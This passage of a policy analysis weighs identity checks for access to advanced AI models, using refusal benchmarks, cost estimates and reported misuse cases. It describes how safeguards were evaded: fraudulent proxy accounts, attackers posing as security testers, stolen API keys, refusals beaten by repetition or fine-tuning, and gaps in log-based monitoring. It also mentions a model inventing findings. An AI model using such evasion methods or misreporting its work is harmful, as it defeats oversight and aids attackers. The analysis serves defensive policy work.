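Wybitul's promise to honest users is harder to assess. If a developer asks for verification only where it would otherwise refuse, users lose nothing and gain a way to get an answer. But the developer also decides what to refuse, and it may refuse more once customers can get answers by verifying their identity. Anthropic's record doesn't show this so far. It blocked nearly all biology on Fable 5 before biologists could apply for an exemption, then loosened the rules for everyone while it built the verification programme.

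The claim about safety is weaker, because Wybitul assumes that developers can make verification strict enough to deter the overwhelming majority of misusers but offers no data on how many misusers would pass. The basic identity check costs less than $2 per user but, like other document checks, doesn't show intent. A biosafety certificate is better evidence of professional need, but many honest people don't have one.

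The defence against questions split into parts has a similar problem. The classifier has to recognize each part as sensitive, but Wybitul concedes that some dangerous projects consist entirely of knowledge that ordinary research also needs. The developer must then restrict useful science or let the parts through. Anthropic keeps records of traffic on its strongest models for 30 days to try to find attacks spread over many requests, though some business customers can now avoid storing data with the company.

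Wybitul also estimates that even a crude system that required verification for every question about pathogens would affect only about 0.85% of queries. The estimate comes from a keyword search of the topics in a million conversations on Anthropic's free and Pro plans, so it leaves out businesses and programs using the API. It is also an average over all users. Most never ask about pathogens, but a virologist might need verification for most of a day's work. Fable 5's low average fallback rate was misleading in the same way.

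Still, a virologist would only have to verify once, while a classifier without an identity check can interrupt the same person every day. For experts who can get the credentials, Wybitul's system is probably better than the one Anthropic launched with Fable 5. No one has tested whether it would also stop more people from misusing the model.

### Sorting biology requests

A request-level check needs a clear rule about which questions require verification. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, propose one for biology. They had 15 experts write 542 questions and divided them into three sets:

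| Set | Questions | Example | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | How to obtain a live, high-risk pathogen | Nobody, except vetted researchers testing safeguards |
| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | 149 | Detailed methods for engineering viruses | Verified scientists with institutional oversight |
| Related Biology | 144 | Ordinary biology and general facts about risky subjects | Everyone |

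Verification makes a difference only for requests in the middle set. Under this scheme, a chatbot wouldn't help even a virologist with excellent credentials obtain a live, high-risk pathogen. This limit is sensible because credentials can't show what someone will do with the answer.

Marshall and colleagues asked 52 models each question ten times, as an ordinary, unverified user would. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the strictest and refused 96.4% of the 398 questions in the two restricted sets. It also refused 23.7% of the 144 harmless questions. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions, but many of them also answered most of the restricted ones. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused only 5.6% of the restricted questions.

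The strict models' false alarms were concentrated among harmless questions on risky subjects, which are the hardest to distinguish from restricted ones. For each of the four strictest models, more than 40% of the restricted questions it answered were on the same theme, which Marshall and colleagues keep secret. Someone seeking to misuse a model on that theme would seldom need credentials, because the safeguards usually fail to recognize the danger.

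Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on restricted questions rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, with almost no change in its answers to harmless ones, so greater safety doesn't always mean more false alarms. Over the same period, GPT-5.5's refusal rate on restricted questions fell from 67.2% to 52.3%. A verification rule built on such safeguards could therefore become much stricter or looser within weeks without any change to the rule.

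BioTIER measures whether a model answers, but it doesn't measure whether the answer would help someone cause harm, and it leaves out jailbreaks and long conversations. The researchers haven't tested the verified tier, and they expect problems with shared credentials, forged evidence, uneven supervision and the difficulty of proving intent. Still, their questions show why a spending threshold is a poor safeguard for biology. Each is a single request that would probably cost no more than a few dollars to answer, even with a great deal of reasoning.

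### Combining spending and content

The three designs have different gaps, as a few typical cases show.

| Case | Spending threshold | Model-level check | Request-level check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dangerous biology question | No ID needed | ID needed on the restricted model | ID needed if the classifier recognizes the danger |
| Long attack from one account | ID needed if the total is high enough | ID needed on the restricted model | ID needed unless the attacker disguises the work |
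| Attack divided among many accounts | No ID needed | ID needed for every account | Depends on each request; the overall pattern may go unnoticed |
| Firm modernizing its own code | ID needed | ID needed on the restricted model | Usually no ID needed |
| Virologist doing routine research | Usually no ID needed | ID needed on the restricted model | ID often needed |

A developer could ask for identification when a customer triggers both a spending signal and a content signal, or when either is triggered. To compare these rules with illustrative numbers, suppose classifiers flag 30,000 of the 1,000,000 accounts in the earlier example, including those of 70 of the 100 misusers. Suppose 2,000 of the flagged accounts are also above the spending threshold, and 28 of those belong to misusers.

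| Rule | Accounts checked | Misusers among them | Proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending only | 20,000 | 40 | 1 in 500 |
| Content only | 30,000 | 70 | 1 in 429 |
| Both | 2,000 | 28 | 1 in 71 |
| Either | 48,000 | 82 | 1 in 585 |

Checking only customers who show both signals makes sense when the check is expensive or intrusive, such as a staff review of a company's security work. The developer can examine 2,000 customers much more carefully than 20,000, but it would miss 72 of the 100 misusers and would still need ordinary safeguards for the customers it doesn't check. Checking customers who show either signal finds the most misusers but also burdens the most honest customers, which may be acceptable if the check is quick and the possible harm is severe.

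For dangerous biology questions, it is better to base identity checks on the content of the request alone. A rule that also required high spending would miss the most concerning questions, which cost little to answer, and checking every heavy user would include many people who never ask about biology.

Combining the two makes more sense for long cyberattacks, which need many steps, each of which may look like routine defence. Total spending is still a crude measure, because defenders are heavy users too. A developer could instead count only what an account spends on flagged dual-use work. For example, it might let anyone spend $50 a month searching for software flaws before asking for identification. A $168 attack would exceed that limit before it was a third complete.

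False alarms would cause trouble for very large customers. If a firm spends $100,000 a month and the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of its work, mistakes alone add up to $100 of flagged use a month. The developer could avoid this by also requiring flagged work to make up at least 1% of the account's total. To hide a $168 attack among harmless requests, an attacker would then have to spend about $16,800 in total. This would deter attackers much more than the cost of the attack itself, but it fails if the attacker divides the work among small accounts or takes over a large customer's account.

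Developers have begun to combine evidence about requests with evidence about accounts. OpenAI, for example, treats high-risk accounts more strictly on GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says the company is factoring "account trust signals" into its safeguards so that they block fewer legitimate requests. It doesn't say what the signals are or whether they include spending.

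## Misuse by people who pass or evade the check

People can evade an identity check by using a false identity, taking over somebody else's account or getting help from inside an approved organization. Someone may also pass the check honestly and misuse their access later. Most of the documented cases come from Anthropic's own investigations, so they include only what the company detected and chose to publish. Many also predate July 2026, when its identity checks took effect under the new privacy policy, so we can only estimate what a check would have changed in those cases.

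### False identities

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges between these accounts and Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services that resell access. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, and whenever Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

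The copying grew during the year. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes campaigns to seven Chinese companies and gives figures for five.

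| Company | Period | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one proxy network |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not published |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 over ten days |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

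A spending threshold would probably have missed many of these accounts. The accounts in the February figures averaged about 670 exchanges each. If each exchange cost 5 cents, the average account would have spent about $33 in total.

Requiring a document from every account would have been a bigger obstacle. If people lent their passport and face for $50 each, verifying 24,000 accounts would cost $1.2 million, which might deter a small reseller but not a large technology company. Zhipu, with 273 accounts, would have paid less than $14,000. An identity check would therefore have delayed the copying and made it more expensive, but probably wouldn't have stopped it. Lawfare describes a grey market that already helps customers in mainland China get past location, phone number, bank card and even live biometric checks.

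A business check might not have stopped MiniMax either, because MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company with no obvious connection to itself. The shell company's registration papers could have been genuine, so a developer would have needed to find out who ultimately owned it.

Safeguards on the model had a clearer effect when Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity abilities. Zhipu gave up because the safeguards made the results worse. Its staff switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's model, whose safeguards they considered weaker.

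Other misusers lie about their profession. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-backed group using Claude Code to spy on about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins. Claude also exaggerated and sometimes invented findings, so the operators had to check its work.

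The operators had told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Anthropic hasn't said whether it had checked the identity of anyone behind the accounts. A business check would have made the group support its story with evidence from outside the conversation, which would probably have delayed it somewhat. But a government can issue real passports and set up real companies, so the names on file might not have led investigators to the people responsible.

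The attack went on long enough for Anthropic's detection systems to flag the group's behaviour. The company spent the next ten days banning accounts and working out how far the operation had spread.

### Stolen and resold accounts

In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist used Claude to attack European political parties, media organizations and think tanks. The attacks lasted a month and relied entirely on API keys stolen from other customers. The hacktivist took about 140,000 records from one political campaign platform, including some that contained people's political opinions.

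An identity check on the owners of those keys wouldn't have stopped the attack. It could also have misled investigators, because the attacker's requests came from innocent customers' accounts and were mixed with their normal traffic. The attacker didn't pay for the computation, so a spending threshold might have led the developer to question the victim.

Other criminals now seek out AI accounts in the same way. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack more organizations. Anthropic also describes a Russian-speaking group that attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. The group wanted access to an unreleased Claude model but never got it.

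Some victims hand over their accounts without realizing it. One group advertised cheap access to Claude, but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole their Anthropic login details to resell. Stricter identity checks could make selling stolen accounts more profitable, because a verified account is worth more to someone who can't pass the check.

### Insiders at approved organizations

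On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and its restricted release to selected partners. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement.

The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* adds that an employee of one of Anthropic's contractors appears to have helped. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems, and had no evidence that the access went beyond those systems or affected its own core systems. It doesn't appear to have published the outcome.

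The group reportedly acted out of curiosity, and *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) repeats Bloomberg's finding that the group hadn't used the model for cyberattacks. The controls would still have let in a more dangerous group by the same route.

Verifying the contractor as a company wouldn't have prevented this, since the company was presumably genuine and had a reason to have access. Verifying each person and tying their access to a hardware key would have made it much harder for other forum members to use the model on their own. The insider could still have run requests for them, but under the insider's own name, which would have made the leak easier to trace.

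The risk also increases with the number of people who have access. David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of employees at the approved companies probably had access and that a leak was bound to happen. If each person has, say, a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking access in a year, the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − 0.999ⁿ

Here n is the number of people, and the formula assumes they act independently. The chance of a leak is 63% for 1,000 people, about 7% for the 75 users Anthropic allows an organization with Red Team Access, and 2.5% for the 25 allowed under Specialized Access. The limits protect each organization better than they protect the programme as a whole, because a hundred organizations with 75 users each would have 7,500 people, and a leak somewhere would be almost certain.

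### Verified users who turn to harm

No developer appears to have published a case in which a customer passed an identity check, received relaxed safeguards and then used them in an attack. The closest documented case involves a suspected ShinyHunters affiliate. While stealing data from companies and extorting them, this attacker claimed to have collected genuine bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the victims.

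If the claim is true, the attacker had a real record of reporting flaws responsibly, which would have supported an application for Defense Access. An identity check would have given investigators a name afterwards, provided the attacker had used their own documents.

In May 2026 Anthropic found a researcher outside the United States using Claude to plan work on making bird flu viruses better adapted to mammals. The researcher appeared to belong to a credible institution but had hidden their location. They used two of Anthropic's weaker models, and the company estimates that these gave mainly clerical help.

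A check on nationality or location might have excluded this person, but a check on professional purpose might not have, because such research can help scientists recognize a dangerous natural strain as well as produce one. Anthropic concludes from this and four similar cases that it can safely offer its strongest biology abilities only through programmes for trusted users. Such a programme has to assess the research as well as the researcher, because a real scientist at a real institution may still be doing dangerous work.

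The lack of a confirmed case among verified users is only mildly encouraging, because the programmes are new and few organizations had access to Mythos between December 2025 and August 2026, the period Anthropic's September report covers. Anthropic found no cyberattacks carried out with Mythos in that period. It also found none with Fable, which was open to any paying customer, so the safeguards may explain much of the absence of attacks.

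### Controls after approval

Developers mostly catch misusers by monitoring their activity. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse that it found through automated safeguards and investigations. Several rules for verified customers are meant to make such detection possible or to limit the damage misusers can do before they are detected.

The most basic safeguard against such misuse is keeping records. Anthropic retains data for 30 days on its strongest models, and it also requires data retention by default from everyone in the Cyber Verification Program. A classifier that checks one request at a time may not flag a network scan on Monday, a password test on Wednesday and a large download on Friday. With all three on record, an automated system or a human reviewer can recognize an attack.

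Thirty days of records would have covered the ten-day investigation of the Chinese espionage group, but would leave little margin for a month-long campaign like the hacktivist's. If Anthropic discovered such an attack on day 40, records of the first ten days would be gone unless it had already flagged them and kept them longer.

The programme can remove participants that serve outsiders without separate approval. A case from May 2026 shows why. A platform outside the countries Anthropic serves was giving dozens of life scientists, some from military institutions, access to Claude. One request was for help with a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic's classifier blocked the request, but a developer that had verified only the platform would have known nothing about the scientists using it.

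Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use a stolen key. If the seven-day limit for Defense Access had applied to the key that the ShinyHunters affiliates used for three weeks, they would have lost access at least two weeks sooner. The hacktivist had many keys and might have stolen more as those expired.

Defense Access will stop accepting API keys on December 15, and Anthropic recommends replacing them with workload identity federation. A program using this method obtains a signed token from the platform where it runs and exchanges it for temporary access to Claude. This removes the risk of leaving a permanent key in public code by mistake, but an attacker who controls the customer's machine may still be able to request access from it.

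Anthropic can also restrict or withdraw a customer's access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. But the operator of the biology platform returned within days of being banned, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions registered under new identities. Anthropic says it now requires identity verification from accounts that show signs of resale or of use from unsupported countries, and bans those that fail, but it hasn't published how many pass.

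Even a lasting ban can't undo finished work. Anthropic banned a subscriber, probably an independent consultant, who had used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service. The system could monitor about 25 million SIM cards. It ran on the agency's own computers with a local AI model, so the ban ended the consultant's use of Claude but left the system running.

### Monitoring when customers keep their own data

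Banks, hospitals and government agencies often don't want an AI company to store their prompts, so some have zero data retention, under which the developer doesn't keep the text after processing it. Classifiers can still block a request as it passes through, but nobody at the developer can later review several weeks of requests. The biology platform used a zero-retention service to hide what its customers were asking, and they continued to reach Claude through such services after the ban.

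Anthropic has designed a compromise, which Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, describes as combining zero data retention with automated monitoring. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the process works roughly as follows:

1. The customer sends a request and Claude answers it.
2. The system stores the prompt and the answer in cloud storage that the customer controls.
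3. Anthropic's automated monitoring examines the stored records for signs of misuse.

The monitoring can therefore compare requests from different days without Anthropic keeping its own copy of them. The system wasn't yet generally available in early December. Until it is, eligible members of the Cyber Verification Program who already have zero data retention can keep using that setting with Mythos 5.2, so Anthropic has less to examine if one of them misuses the model.

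If the customer holds the records and the misuser works for the customer, an administrator might delete or alter the evidence. A developer could detect this by keeping a cryptographic hash of each exchange, which is a short code calculated from the text. If someone later changed even one character, the text would no longer match its code, and a deleted record would leave a code with no text. Anthropic hasn't said whether its system works this way.

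Human review is harder too. An automated monitor may flag an authorized penetration test, and somebody has to read the exchange to find out that it was authorized. Anthropic normally requires such review for verified cybersecurity customers. Amazon's Bedrock cloud service doesn't yet support it, so only organizations exempt from data retention can currently use the programme there. If the customer's own staff review the exchanges, the developer has to trust them to report a colleague's misuse.

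### Accountability and the record of banks

Since so many misusers could get past a check, its main value may be that the developer knows whom to hold responsible afterwards. That argument is strongest for approved organizations, because they have contracts, named staff and a reputation to protect, and most are in countries where courts or police can reach them.

It is weaker for the copying campaigns and the state-backed group. Anthropic traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers by examining information attached to their requests, and did not mention any identity documents. DeepSeek was still copying Claude in July, because Anthropic could do little to the people it identified beyond banning their accounts. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

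A verified name would be more useful against someone who misuses a model on a small scale. The companies that did the copying sent millions of requests, which gave investigators many clues. A person who runs one attack leaves far fewer clues, so the name on the account might be the best lead.

Banks have checked their customers for decades, but a great deal of criminal money still gets through. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1% of the criminal money that passes through the financial system. This estimate doesn't measure how many criminals the checks deter, since nobody can count those who never tried to open an account.

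Some people get past identity checks because firms don't always carry them out. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers who wanted to remain anonymous and sent thousands of emails to firms that set up companies for clients. International standards call for such firms to identify their clients, but nearly half of the replies contained no request for proper identification. An AI developer that runs every applicant through the same automated process should be more consistent, although the companies that resell its models may not be.

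Criminals also defeat checks that firms do carry out. The Russian-speaking group that attacked AI companies had stockpiled verified accounts on exchanges and online marketplaces. It also tricked people into completing genuine identity checks and then took over their verified sessions. Those checks worked as designed but recorded the victims' identities.

AI developers that keep records have one advantage over banks, because they can read what a customer asked the model to do, while a bank sees a payment's amount and destination and must guess its purpose. But a bank can sometimes freeze money before a criminal withdraws it, and a developer has no way to recall stolen data. One of the ShinyHunters break-ins went from first access to bulk theft within hours, so having the attacker's correct name on file would probably have helped the police more than the victim.

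## Open-weight models and how long a restriction stays useful

Someone who fails an identity check at OpenAI or Anthropic can instead download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters, or weights, the developer has published. The developer can't check who uses that copy, monitor it or take it back. Many open-weight models are trained to refuse harmful requests, but people with the weights can often remove the refusals with further training. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards barely hindered its tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a hacking task, but AISI got past this by repeating the request a few times.

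An identity check on a closed model is most useful for abilities that open-weight models don't yet have. How long it stays useful depends on the capability lag, which is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it.

### How far behind open-weight models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag at release by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first had an equal or better score. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. The lag then grows daily until somebody publishes a better open-weight model, so by December 3 it was 93 days. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 175 days behind at its release.

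Earlier flagship models had lags at release of 71 days (Llama 3.1 405B), 130 days (DeepSeek-R1) and 95 days (Kimi K3), so the lag hasn't steadily grown or shrunk.

Other estimates are a little longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months for January to May 2026, up from about three months in an October 2025 estimate. Epoch AI compares the 2026 gap with the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on METR's measurements of how long a task models can complete. In those measurements, the length of task that closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)) as open-weight models can. When the best closed model can handle a 12-hour task, the best open-weight model can handle one of about seven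 hours.

Estimates of the lag depend heavily on the choice of tests. Signal and Syntax reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind on tests from several fields. AISI put the same model five months behind on isolated hacking tasks. Raschka points out that AI companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, in which case their real lead is longer than the public dates suggest.

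### The lag in cybersecurity and biology

AISI tested the cyber ability of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in June 2026. On 70 isolated tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In the simulated network The Last Ones, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released during most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than isolated tasks. In October, Epoch AI put Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on its own index of cyber ability.

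AISI and CAISI then tested Kimi K3 together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of 32 in The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights in late July, less than four months after Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, in April, although Mythos Preview had succeeded more often.

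Kimi K3 was much further behind at writing exploits. ExploitBench includes 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Kimi K3 never got as far as using one to run its own code, while the strongest US models did so with an average of 20. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a similar pattern. Kimi K3 was far more reliable than GLM-5.2 in long attacks but had no confirmed successes on Irregular's hardest set of tasks.

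These comparisons probably overstate the advantage that closed models would give an unverified misuser, because the evaluators switched off the US models' safeguards. In OpenAI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out almost no advanced security requests for an ordinary customer. An attacker may therefore get more help from a weaker model that attempts the work than from a stronger one that refuses.

None of these evaluations estimates how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in dangerous biology, and AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other fields. The evidence on biology concerns safeguards. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the US models it was compared with, and noted that people who run the model themselves can get around its safeguards. DeepSeek-V3.1 also rarely refused to answer Marshall and colleagues' restricted questions. For questions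 that such a model can answer correctly, an identity check on a closed model would add little protection. A check could still matter for harder work, such as designing proteins, if closed models are much better at it. The general lag of two to six months is only a rough guide to how long that advantage would last.

### What it takes to run one

The best open-weight models are far too large for a home computer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each. Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi K3*, lists a Dell server with Nvidia B300 chips as compatible hardware. Such servers cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

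A misuser would more likely rent a server. If a suitable one costs $50 an hour, a 15-hour attack would cost $750. The server can run many agents at once, so several simultaneous attacks might cost little more than one. The rental company could ask for identification, but Egan and Heim's proposal for cloud providers wouldn't require it because its threshold was far higher.

It's often cheaper to pay a hosting company by the token. AISI estimated the cost of using 100 million tokens in one of its simulated networks at the developers' list prices:

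- Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85
- GLM-5.2: $46
- DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19

A company that hosts an open-weight model can keep records and ban customers, so using a hosted model is less private than running a downloaded copy. But many companies can host the same model, so a customer banned by one can try another.

People with less money or technical skill can use smaller models. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best closed models within a year. Developers can also attach licence conditions to their weights, but criminals have little reason to obey them. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* describes Kimi K3's licence as restrictive.

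### Whether more tokens make up for a weaker model

Someone who runs an open-weight model can use as many tokens as they can pay for without reaching a threshold that triggers an identity check, but this helps them less than one would expect from the low prices.

AISI first compared the models on isolated tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. When it raised the limit to 50 million on a larger set of tasks, each open-weight model still matched the same closed model. The extra tokens helped open-weight and closed models about equally, so they didn't shorten the lag. An attacker could give an open-weight model a larger budget than a closed one, but the extra tokens help only while the model keeps making progress. In The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, with plenty of its 100 million tokens left. AISI can't tell whether the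 model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of the long task.

Repeated attempts help an attacker more if the model sometimes succeeds. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate is 10% and the attempts are independent, an attacker would need 22 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success, which would cost $1,870 at an illustrative $85 per attempt. With the strongest closed model, which succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts, the attacker would need only two on the same assumptions.

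So a weaker model might make a single attack ten times as expensive and still leave it affordable. But the attacker also needs a target that tolerates 22 break-in attempts, and a company with working intrusion detection probably wouldn't. One success in ten is also weak evidence, since the true rate could be from below 1% to about 45%. Further attempts may not help at all on tasks the model can never do, such as the ExploitBench exploits on which Kimi K3 failed every time.

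### How Moonshot limited Kimi K3.1 Pro

Once a developer has published a model's weights, any lasting protection has to come from what the model never learned. Moonshot AI tried to protect Kimi K3.1 Pro this way. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training.

Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had noticed the model getting better at finding and exploiting flaws as this training grew, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for success. It removed both and kept ordinary programming.

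It then gave the model recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. For each flaw, the model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to run its own code on the target. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these success rates:

| Model | Tasks solved |
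|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The extra training would have added about 57 points to Kimi K3's score, and the cuts removed 9.5 of them, or one-sixth. That makes little difference to an attacker, who can try another flaw when one attempt fails. Hacking ability appears to depend heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep because customers pay for it. A developer that gave up more of that skill might remove more of the danger, but its product would be worse.

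Missing knowledge is still a more robust safeguard than a trained refusal, because rewording a request can't bring out a skill the model doesn't have. The remaining weakness is that anyone with the weights and enough computing power can train the model further on their own security material, and Moonshot's test doesn't measure how hard that would be.

Moonshot said it aims not to publish weights that extend "the absolute frontier" of cyber ability, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on a Reuters report. Moonshot says the released model remains behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. But those closed models block most exploit work for customers their developers haven't vetted, so for those people the better comparison is with other models they can download. On Moonshot's figures, the uncut model would have beaten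 DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, and the released one doesn't. The cuts may therefore have kept Moonshot from raising the limit of what anyone can do without a check, though the evidence is a single test that Moonshot designed and ran.

### What attackers were using in late 2026

On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI agents. Its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, discusses "agentic offensive frameworks", software that directs an AI model through the steps of a break-in. Security teams built these tools to test their own defences. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC attributed the falling cost of attacks largely to the wide availability of such frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

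Attackers don't need to pass a developer's identity check if they use an open-weight model, which has none, or resold access, for which someone else has passed or evaded the check. The best-known framework, Artex, was reportedly behind a break-in at the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-backed groups use it.

The NCSC doesn't say how many attackers use each route, or whether any turned to open-weight models because a closed developer had refused them. Some may simply have chosen the cheapest option. The NCSC found that the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses and gained no ability that a typical attacker lacked before. The agents helped by working faster and searching more thoroughly. If most attacks are like this, few attackers need the abilities that OpenAI and Anthropic restrict.

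There is some evidence of displacement, in which a blocked misuser switches to another model or supplier. Zhipu did this when Fable's safeguards hindered it. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, points out that Anthropic can see only misuse of its own models and that skilled attackers may deliberately go elsewhere. Developers' published cases would then contain the least information about the people who are best at avoiding detection.

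### An estimate of the misuse prevented

A simple formula shows how these factors combine:

share of misuse prevented = n × s × (1 − d)

Here n is the share of misuse that needs the restricted ability, s is the share of those misusers the check stops, and d is the share of stopped misusers who switch to another model without losing anything.

Suppose 1,000 people plan misuse. The restricted ability matters to half of them (n = 0.5), and the check stops 60% of those 500 (s = 0.6), or 300 people. If half of the 300 carry on with another model (d = 0.5), the check prevents 150 cases, or 15% of the original 1,000. If 90% carry on (d = 0.9), it prevents only 30, or 3%.

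These values are illustrative, and d is the hardest to measure because a developer can't observe people after they leave. The formula also counts a case as prevented if the person switches and does somewhat worse, although a slower attack may still succeed. It gives every case equal weight, so if the few attacks that need the best models are also the most damaging, a check that prevents 3% of cases could prevent a larger share of the harm.

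The formula shows that stricter checks make sense mainly when misusers have no good alternative. If d is 0.9, improving the check so that s rises from 0.6 to 0.9 prevents only another 1.5% of misuse. If d is 0.5, the same improvement prevents another 7.5%.

### How the lag limits the benefit

The value of d changes over time. When a closed model first gains an ability, blocked misusers have to settle for a worse alternative. Once an open-weight model has the same ability, most of them can switch to it without loss.

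Suppose that d is 0.2 until then and 0.9 afterwards, with n and s as before. The check prevents 24% of misuse during the lag and 3% after it. Over the first year, the average depends on the length of the lag:

| Capability lag | Average share of misuse prevented in the first year |
|---|---|
| 2 months | 6.5% |
| 4 months | 10% |
| 7 months | 15% |
| 10 months | 20.5% |

The two-month row is close to Kimi K3.1 Pro's general lag at release. The four- and seven-month rows are AISI's cyber estimates for 2026, and ten months was the upper end of its range for 2025. In this example, a drop in the lag from ten months to four would halve the benefit. If the lag is four months, a developer that waits three months after release to introduce the check would also lose most of the benefit.

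Each restriction eventually loses most of its value, but a developer that keeps releasing stronger models can restrict each new ability. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, can complete AISI's hardest simulated attack. If open-weight models continue to lag closed models by four to seven months, one with similar abilities would appear between early January and early April 2027. This projection is rough, and AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that closed models have made since April.

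The lag could also grow. Three of the companies that Anthropic accused of copying Claude (Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu) publish leading open-weight models. An identity check that made copying slower might delay their next models, which would help even against misusers who never use Claude. How much these companies gain from copying is unclear, so the benefit could be large or negligible. InternetUA reports that in October China proposed export controls on technology that uses AI to generate malware, along with limits on tools that find flaws automatically. If those rules applied to published weights, Chinese companies might release less capable models or none.

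### Whether the delay helps defenders

AISI calls the lag preparation time, because defenders with access to the strongest closed models can use it to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar tools. Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the clearest example. If the owners fix a flaw before an open-weight model capable of exploiting it is released, the restriction has a lasting effect even though the lag was short.

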